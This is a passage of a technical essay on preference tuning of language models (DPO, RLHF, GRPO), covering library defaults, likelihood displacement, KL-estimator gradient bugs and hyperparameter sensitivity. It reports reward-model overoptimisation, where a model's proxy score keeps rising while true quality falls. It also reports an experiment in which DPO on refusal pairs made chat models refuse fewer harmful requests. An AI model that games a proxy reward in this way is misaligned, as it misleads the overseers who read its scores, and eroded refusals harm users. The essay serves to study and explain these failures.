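# Preference tuning by engineers who do not understand it: what can go wrong, and what applied statistics suggests

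## What preference tuning does, and how it became a script anyone can run

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers apply it once a model can already write and follow instructions, to shape qualities that are hard to put into rules, such as tone, length and tact. It used to require a team that knew reinforcement learning. Since 2023, anyone who can rent a graphics processor and edit a Python file has been able to do it with free software.

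Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants the firm's chat assistant to answer customers more plainly. She downloads a small model that already follows instructions, and a file in which every row holds a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Then she opens Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a tool in the free library TRL, and copies the quick-start script. Apart from the lines that load the software, the script has two statements, one that names the model and the data and one that starts the training. By running it, she accepts more than a hundred settings that she has never looked at. The run ends without an error, the logged loss has fallen, and she has a new model to put in front of customers.

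### From imitating answers to comparing them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. After its initial training on bulk text, a model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model prompted with a question about the capital of France continues with questions about Germany and Italy.

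Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cures this by imitation. The developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. SFT offers examples to copy and nothing to avoid.

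Comparisons supply the missing half, and they are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Each one consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To learn from it, a developer needs some link between the quality of two answers and the chance that a judge picks one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

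$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the answer's reward, a hidden score, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula assumes that all the judgements reflect a single scale of quality. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that real preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that different judges want different things.

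Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the scores and then trains against them. The developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, often a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, by lowering $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs; $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own adjustable numbers. Next the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to achieve

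$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward: the average score over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the model itself writes. The second is a penalty for drift. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before preference tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from it:

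$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model favours answers that were improbable under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from answers like those of the SFT model, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the tuned model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

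### One loss in place of two stages

RLHF in this form keeps several large models in memory and generates text throughout training, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable. Their way round starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, the best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those scaled probabilities over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes them add up to one. In practice that sum is out of reach, since the possible answers are far too many. But the same equation can be solved for the reward. Write $c^*(x,y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the best model. Then

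$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(c^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), with no separate reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c_\theta(x,y_w) - c_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big].$$

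The average $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is over all the pairs in the dataset, and $c_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. At the first step, $c_\theta$ is zero for both answers, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $c_\theta$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $c_\theta$ for the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, it can fall while both answers become less likely.

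Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, goes back to reinforcement learning but drops the extra network that older algorithms train to predict an answer's score. The model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or a checking program gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer's advantage is its standing within that group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

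where std is the standard deviation. If two of four answers to a sum are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}A_i \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

with $|y_i|$ the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the current probability of its $t$-th token divided by the probability at the time of writing. In full, the method also clips $\rho_{i,t}$, so that no single update moves the model far. The reward can be anything that returns a number. The demonstration script in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the highest reward to answers exactly 20 characters long, whatever their content.

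### Where the know-how went

The DPO loss takes a few lines of code, and the original paper's abstract said the method needed little tuning of settings. But Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, recalls that the paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. In his book, he says the main surprise was that the learning rates had to be very low. Developers then adopted DPO quickly, using it for Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 that year and later for Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B.

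The lessons of those months were built into the libraries' defaults. In an older release, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had the user supply the reference model and showed $\beta$ in the example script. The current quick-start script mentions neither. The example in EasyDeL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Trainer*, from another library, uses the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of passes through the data as TRL's defaults. An engineer in 2026 can therefore start from a workable learning rate without knowing that people once had trouble finding one.

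These are the choices that the insurance engineer made by leaving them blank.

| Decision | What happens by default in TRL's DPO tool | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | A frozen copy of the starting model | The point from which the loss measures drift |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | How strongly the reference model holds the tuned one back |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, declining steadily, no warm-up | The size of each adjustment |
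| Prompt template | The model's own, if the data come as conversations | The markers that separate user from assistant |
| Masking | Only the answer's tokens count | Whether the model also learns to write prompts |
| Averaging over tokens | None: the tool adds up each answer's log-probabilities | How much weight long answers carry |
| Stopping | After three passes through the data, with no evaluation | How closely the model fits these particular pairs |

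Some of these defaults depend on conditions that the script does not check. Rafailov and colleagues wanted the answers in the file to come from the reference model. When they did not have that model, they first trained a substitute on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. The quick-start script does not include this step, and an engineer who downloads her model from one place and her answers from another may well need it.

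The effect of $\beta$ is hard to judge from its value. For the preferred answer to count as a two-to-one favourite in the loss, the odds between the two answers must shift from the reference model's odds by a factor of 4 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, when $\beta = 0.1$. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a large $\beta$ leaves the model almost unchanged and a small one lets it over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarising.

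They also used batches of 64 pairs, a different optimiser and a warm-up of 150 steps, during which the learning rate rose from zero. TRL uses the same learning rate but has no warm-up and processes 8 pairs at a time on each device. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate about ten times higher for adapters, which are small sets of added weights that an engineer can train instead of the whole model, but the example adapter script on the same page uses the default rate.

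The chat template, masking and length limit determine which text the model is trained on. A chat template wraps each message in special markers for its role, and the same markers should be present when the model is used. TRL applies the template automatically to conversational data, but with plain text the engineer must apply it herself. Masking removes the prompt from the loss, so that the model learns to answer customers rather than imitate them. Leaving it out of SFT would train the model on the customers' messages too, but leaving it out of the plain DPO loss would do little harm, because both answers share the prompt and its contribution cancels. Problems with the length limit are easier to miss. By default, TRL cuts text from the end to fit 1,024 tokens, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens leaves room for only 24 tokens of answer.

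The way a program averages losses over tokens can lead training to favour long-winded answers or penalise approaches that need space. Lambert compares three methods using two answers, one of five tokens with losses 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, the other of ten tokens with nine losses of 1 and one of 10. Averaging within each answer and then across the two gives 2.35, and each token of the short answer has twice as much influence on the model as a token of the long one. Averaging over all fifteen tokens together gives 2.2, and each token has equal influence. Dividing each answer's total by a fixed length of ten gives 1.4 and 1.9; tokens again have equal influence, so the longer answer has more in total. DPO's plain sum also has a length bias, and TRL offers a variant that divides by the number of tokens.

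TRL's defaults for GRPO differ from the published formula. *grpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's reference page, lists a default $\beta$ of zero, at which the software does not load a reference model. The software also averages over all tokens in the batch by default, and the page advises against the per-answer averaging in the formula above. These may be good choices, but a ready-made configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for training in the style of DeepSeek's R1 model, sets $\beta$ to 0.001. An engineer who reports that she "used GRPO" could have used either setting.

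The choice of when to stop training has the least justification. The tool makes a fixed three passes over the data, evaluates the model only if the user supplies separate data and turns evaluation on, and keeps the last version of the model rather than the best. Lambert says reward models are commonly trained for a single pass to avoid overfitting. DPO also fits a reward model, inside the language model, but that alone does not prove that three passes are too many.

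### Three terms from statistics

Scientists have long used software to run significance tests, often without understanding the theory behind them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this mechanical testing the "null ritual." It is the closest precedent for engineers who run preference tuning without understanding it.

Suppose an engineer shows a colleague unlabelled answers from the old and new models to 20 questions, and the colleague picks the new model 15 times. The null hypothesis is that the models do not differ, so each pick is a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme, here 15 or more picks for the new model, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions (such as that the picks are independent) are true. It is about 0.02, but this does not mean there is a 2% chance that the new model is no better.

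Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. If the new model's answers would win 60% of comparisons in the long run, and the engineer accepts an improvement only when the p-value is below 0.05, the new model must win at least 15 of 20 comparisons. The power of that test is about 13%. With 200 questions, it rises to about 86%.

### Not knowing, not checking, not needing to check

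Three different things may be wrong at the insurance company, and they are easy to confuse. The engineer may not know the theory, and be unable to say what $\beta$ multiplies or why there is a reference model. She may not check the result, looking at the loss curve but reading none of the answers. Or she may have no incentive to check, because her manager counts releases and any fault will show up months later in another department's complaints.

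Each of these conditions can occur without the others. Someone who has never seen the Bradley–Terry formula can still read two hundred answers from before and after training and refuse to release the model, while a researcher who can derive the DPO loss may skip that reading because they trust the derivation. The remedies also differ. A course in the theory does little for someone who already knows it but has a deadline, and a better dashboard does little if nobody will ever ask the engineer about it. The question is which of them causes the harm.

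## What the mathematics leaves to the engineer's judgement

The losses in the previous section constrain a model less than a newcomer is likely to assume. Even if an engineer copies a recipe correctly and the loss falls, the tuned model can still do something she didn't intend.

### How a preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 40. The loss is then

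$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(-10+40)\big) = -\log\sigma(3) \approx 0.049,$$

down from 0.693 at the start. The curve on the engineer's screen looks excellent. But a drop of 10 in log-probability divides a probability by $e^{10}$, so the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to give the answer that people preferred.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected answers together lose goes to other answers, for which the DPO loss has no term. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. One model gives the preferred answer 90%, the rejected answer 1% and the third answer 9%. Another gives the same answers 0.9%, 0.01% and 99.09%. If both started from the same reference model, they have the same DPO loss, because each makes the preferred answer 90 times as likely as the rejected one. The third answer, which nobody compared,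 may be a paraphrase of the preferred answer or its opposite.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement and produced it in small models by running DPO on a single prompt. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, and the training data marked one token as preferred to another. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. That was harmless, because the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

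Their explanation is geometric. To score the next token, a language model computes a vector from the text so far and takes its dot product with each token's own vector $W$. A larger product means a likelier token. With one-token answers, DPO pushes the text's vector in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, and every other token's score rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that direction. In an invented example, each vector has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how ordinary. The preferred answer $y_w$ is "No", with vector (2, 1), and the rejected answer $y_l$ is "Never", with vector (3, 0). "Yes" is (−2, 1). The push is (−1, 1), which changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. This happens because "Never" is more negative than "No",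 so training separates them by moving away from negative words in general.

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each harmful prompt, they had the original model, which was also the reference model, write two answers, as the inventors of DPO recommend. A judging model then labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose when both answers had the same label. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

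In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, as in the case of "No" and "Never", but with longer answers. An engineer could have checked every label in this file and found no errors.

### Remedies, and a defence of falling probabilities

One remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In the worked example, the DPO loss falls by 0.644 while the added term rises by $10\lambda$, so for any $\lambda$ above about 0.064 the total loss rises and minimizing it no longer favors that change. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop.

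Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by removing the pairs that cause the trouble. They score each pair by

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors that the model computes along the preferred and the rejected answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. On two public preference datasets, pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answer's probability, whereas counting the edits that turn one answer into the other predicted nothing useful. The filter is severe, though. In the refusal experiment they kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (after a correction for length), and refusal rates fell again once they kept more than 15%. From a file of 10,000 pairs, that would leave at most 1,500.

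An easier precaution is to collect pairs of answers that differ in the way that matters. DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

Choosing a remedy from a summary table is less safe. Raheja and Pochhi suggest identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with $(\beta \times \text{gap} - 1)^2$. This sets a target for the gap, so widening it further is not rewarded. But the loss still does not constrain how high or low the two probabilities are, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO in their one-token experiments.

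A falling probability is also no proof of damage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that some fall is to be expected. If SFT has already trained the reference model on the preferred answers, then those answers resemble samples from the reference model, and the average of $c_\theta(x,y_w)$ is roughly

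$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can only go down as the model moves away from its starting point. In experiments with summaries, quality improved at first while this average fell, and only later got worse. An engineer who stopped every run at the first fall would throw away good models. She has to read the model's output to judge whether a fall is harmful.

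### Training past the peak

RLHF has a different weakness because it maximises the score from a reward model, which only estimates what people like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores it received from both the small model and the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

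With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting model, the curve for reinforcement learning was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in the large model's score, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, unrelated to the setting $\beta$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If the formula holds that far, the gain falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the curve was $R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$, and the gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence. Raheja and Pochhi give the best-of-$n$ form as the curve for reinforcement learning, so a reader who relied on their survey would expect too steep a decline.

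Random error in the reward model cannot by itself cause the decline in true quality. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then true quality keeps rising, but by half as much as the score. True quality falls only if there is a different kind of error, such as the reward model giving high scores to poor answers that look nothing like the ones it was trained on.

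In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this, helped less than its place in the formula suggests. The true score depended only on how far the model had drifted, and a heavier penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping it by hand would have. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

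More comparisons do move the peak. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a model can usefully drift for a given amount of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that the gain cannot exceed

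$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed in training, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, the logarithm is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 38%.

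Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, followed the predicted shape closely, but a simple logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a language model, and they again used a large reward model in place of people. The result therefore doesn't give an engineer a specific value to use. It does suggest that the right amount of drift depends on the size of her dataset, whereas TRL's default $\beta$ for DPO is 0.1 regardless of size.

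### The same peak without a reward model

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related loss, each with seven values of $\beta$, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the models drifted. The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted it well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest hardly declined when trained with IPO.

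Runs that were only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference model often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. TRL's default of three passes is twelve times as long. The experiments used old, small models and mainly one task, so a quarter of a pass may not suit other runs, but the result shows how early performance can peak. An engineer could not have found the peak from the training log, because for DPO neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate.

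The cause is that the pairs in the file determine reward differences among only a tiny share of all possible answers. In RLHF, trouble starts when the reward model gives a high score to a poor new answer. DPO scores no new answers during training, but the reward it fits, $\beta c_\theta(x,y)$, is a direct function of the language model's own probabilities. If training happens to raise the reward of an answer outside the file, it also makes the model more likely to write that answer.

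An extreme case is a file with two contradictory judgements, A over B and B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the tuned model also gives them equal probability. The tuned model may give them 50% each, or it may give each almost nothing and put the rest on an answer C that nobody has seen. To check that this was not limited to large models, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences of moves. Training with any of the three losses shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

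The DPO loss also doesn't indicate when to stop training. Each pair has usually been judged only once, and $-\log\sigma$ doesn't reach zero at any finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. A larger $\beta$ slows the widening but doesn't limit it. The formula for the best model in the previous section describes where training would end if the data covered every answer and recorded how strongly people preferred each one. With an ordinary preference file, the engineer has to choose when to stop.

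### A penalty with the wrong gradient

GRPO and other reinforcement-learning methods include the KL divergence explicitly, and the obvious way to program it is wrong. The exact value would require a sum over all possible answers, so software estimates it from answers that the model has just written. For one such answer $y$, leaving out the prompt, let $u = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Three estimates are in common use:

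$$k_1 = u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad k_3 = u + e^{-u} - 1.$$

By definition, $k_1$ equals the KL divergence on average. $k_3$ does too, because $e^{-u} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to one. $k_3$ became popular because it also varies less from sample to sample.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that a correct estimate of the value need not give a correct gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. The average of an estimate $k$ depends on $\theta$ twice, through $k$ itself and through the probabilities of the answers:

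$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

When a programmer adds $k$ to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the term with $\nabla k$, because it treats the sampled answers as fixed. For $k_1$, that term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

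The penalty then adds random noise to the updates and, on average, no pull towards the reference model. For $k_3$, the part that comes from $u$ vanishes in the same way, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = -\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

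This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. To see the sizes involved, suppose there are two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the tuned model gives them 50% each, and training adjusts the log-odds of the first answer.

| Quantity | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.51 | −0.55 |
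| $k_1$ | 0.51 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.73 | −0.55 |
| $k_3$ | 0.51 | −0.40 |

A negative gradient raises the first answer's odds back towards those of the reference model. Only $k_2$ gives the correct gradient, although its value is wrong.

The direction matters because the two divergences penalise different things and, combined with a reward, lead to different final models. The intended one heavily penalises answers that the tuned model writes but the reference model almost never would. The exchanged one penalises dropping answers that the reference model would have given. The names can also confuse readers, because Tang and Munos call the exchanged version "reverse" KL, while *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which derives the same gradients, follows the more common usage and calls it "forward".

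Adding up separate penalties for each token causes another error. An early token changes which tokens are likely to follow, and so changes the later penalties, but the usual code leaves that effect out.

### Who had the error, and how much it mattered

Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct, another open-source training library, among the projects that these errors might affect. They found the same design in the pseudocode of DeepSeek's papers on GRPO and R1, and in the pseudocode or code of later work that borrowed from them, including *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *d1*. They call it a bug, but note that other researchers had treated the exchanged divergence as a design choice. Specialists wrote this code, and the disproof takes only three lines, so a failure to check one step explains the error better than ignorance of the theory does.

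In the paper's tests, the consequences ranged from slight to large. An 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems reached about the same reward for a given drift with $k_3$ as with the correct gradient. It stayed close to its reference model, where the two divergences nearly agree. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ reduced it only a little.

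In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found clearer harm in ordinary training on mathematics. They also varied where the penalty is applied. If a programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, the software computes only the term with $k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which for $k_1$ is the whole correct gradient.

| Estimate | Added to the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
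|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | No pull on average; unstable in several runs | Correct gradient; stable, best results |
| $k_3$ | Exchanged divergence; stable, weaker results | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse |

With Qwen2.5-7B and a light penalty, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger gain, 16%, was on mathematics. Even the stability of $k_3$ depends on the system. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that $k_3$ as a loss made training unstable and $k_2$ kept it steady in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

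An engineer who therefore moves the penalty into the reward may create a new problem if she uses GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO then divides the penalty as well as the reward by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective again. Their method computes each answer's advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts from each token's advantage the penalties of that token and all later ones. This also corrects the neglect of later tokens, and the method improved results in their main experiment, on mathematical reasoning.

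Another repair keeps the penalty in the loss but multiplies each token's estimate by $\rho$, the probability ratio in the GRPO formula. When the model has just written the token, $\rho$ equals one, so the estimate's value doesn't change. But the gradient of $\rho$ is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which restores the missing term for that token. *Paper Index*, a page in a copy of TRL's documentation, now has an example that explicitly turns on a KL bias correction. Shah and colleagues list settings that give the correct gradient in the libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

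For most newcomers to GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's change of the default $\beta$ to zero matters more, because the standard script now has no KL penalty. That may be reasonable when a program checks each answer against a known solution. With a learned reward model, nothing in the objective discourages the model from drifting past the point where performance peaked in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so the engineer has to notice the decline herself.

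### From possible to frequent

A derivation can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes that it is certain. For example, any program that samples answers from the current model and differentiates $k_1$ as a loss gets a penalty whose gradient averages zero, whatever the data. But the derivation does not show how much harm this does, since a run that stays near its reference model may lose almost nothing.

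Displacement and overoptimisation depend much more on how alike the answers in each pair are, how many pairs there are, how large the updates are and when training stops. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models at following general instructions, and infer that displacement may often be harmless there. Their refusal experiment shows that correct labels and a standard procedure can produce a less safe model. But neither the experiment nor any theorem can establish how many companies are training on files in which most pairs compare one refusal with another, or what share of training runs continue after the model has peaked.

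## Experiments on borrowed settings and poor preference data

The mathematics shows only that harm is possible, but experiments can measure how large it is. Researchers start from the same model, change one setting or corrupt a known share of the labels, and see how much worse the tuned model gets. In the experiments published so far, an ordinary-looking choice of settings sometimes cancelled all of DPO's gains, while on other tasks the settings hardly mattered.

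### A grid of settings on five models

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with TRL, the library that the insurance engineer used. Each model went through SFT and then one pass of DPO over 258,622 preference pairs, in batches of 128. Only the learning rate and $\beta$ differed between the DPO runs for a given size. The researchers ran every size with the same nine combinations, pairing learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × $10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added combinations where a size's results looked promising, for a total of 10 to 18 per size. They mention no adapters, so they presumably trained all the weights.

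They scored every finished model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat tests, in which a larger model judges open-ended answers. The other seven, which include multiple-choice science questions and school mathematics, have fixed answers that a program can mark.

One of the chat tests produces Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. The choice of two numbers therefore made a bigger difference than running DPO at all. The worst combinations fell below the SFT model. If the 176 points belong to the best combination, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and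 would lose to it two times in three.

None of these settings would look odd in a script. The learning rates for this model ranged from less than half of TRL's default to eight times it. $\beta$ never went above 0.08, so the grid does not include TRL's default of 0.1. Lower values of $\beta$ let the model move further from the reference model, and the spread might be narrower around the default.

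The 295 points also include some luck, because the researchers ran each combination only once and the gap between the highest and lowest of many noisy scores overstates the true gap. The judges were language models. A second judge ranked the nine shared combinations almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters and up (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27. Two judges can agree because they share a bias, and Mahadik and colleagues recommend human assessment before decisions with serious consequences.

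### Choosing by the loss

A careful engineer might hold back some preference pairs, try several settings and keep the one with the lowest loss on those pairs, the validation loss. This is standard practice in machine learning. Mahadik and colleagues tested it with 1,300 held-back pairs and measured the result as regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

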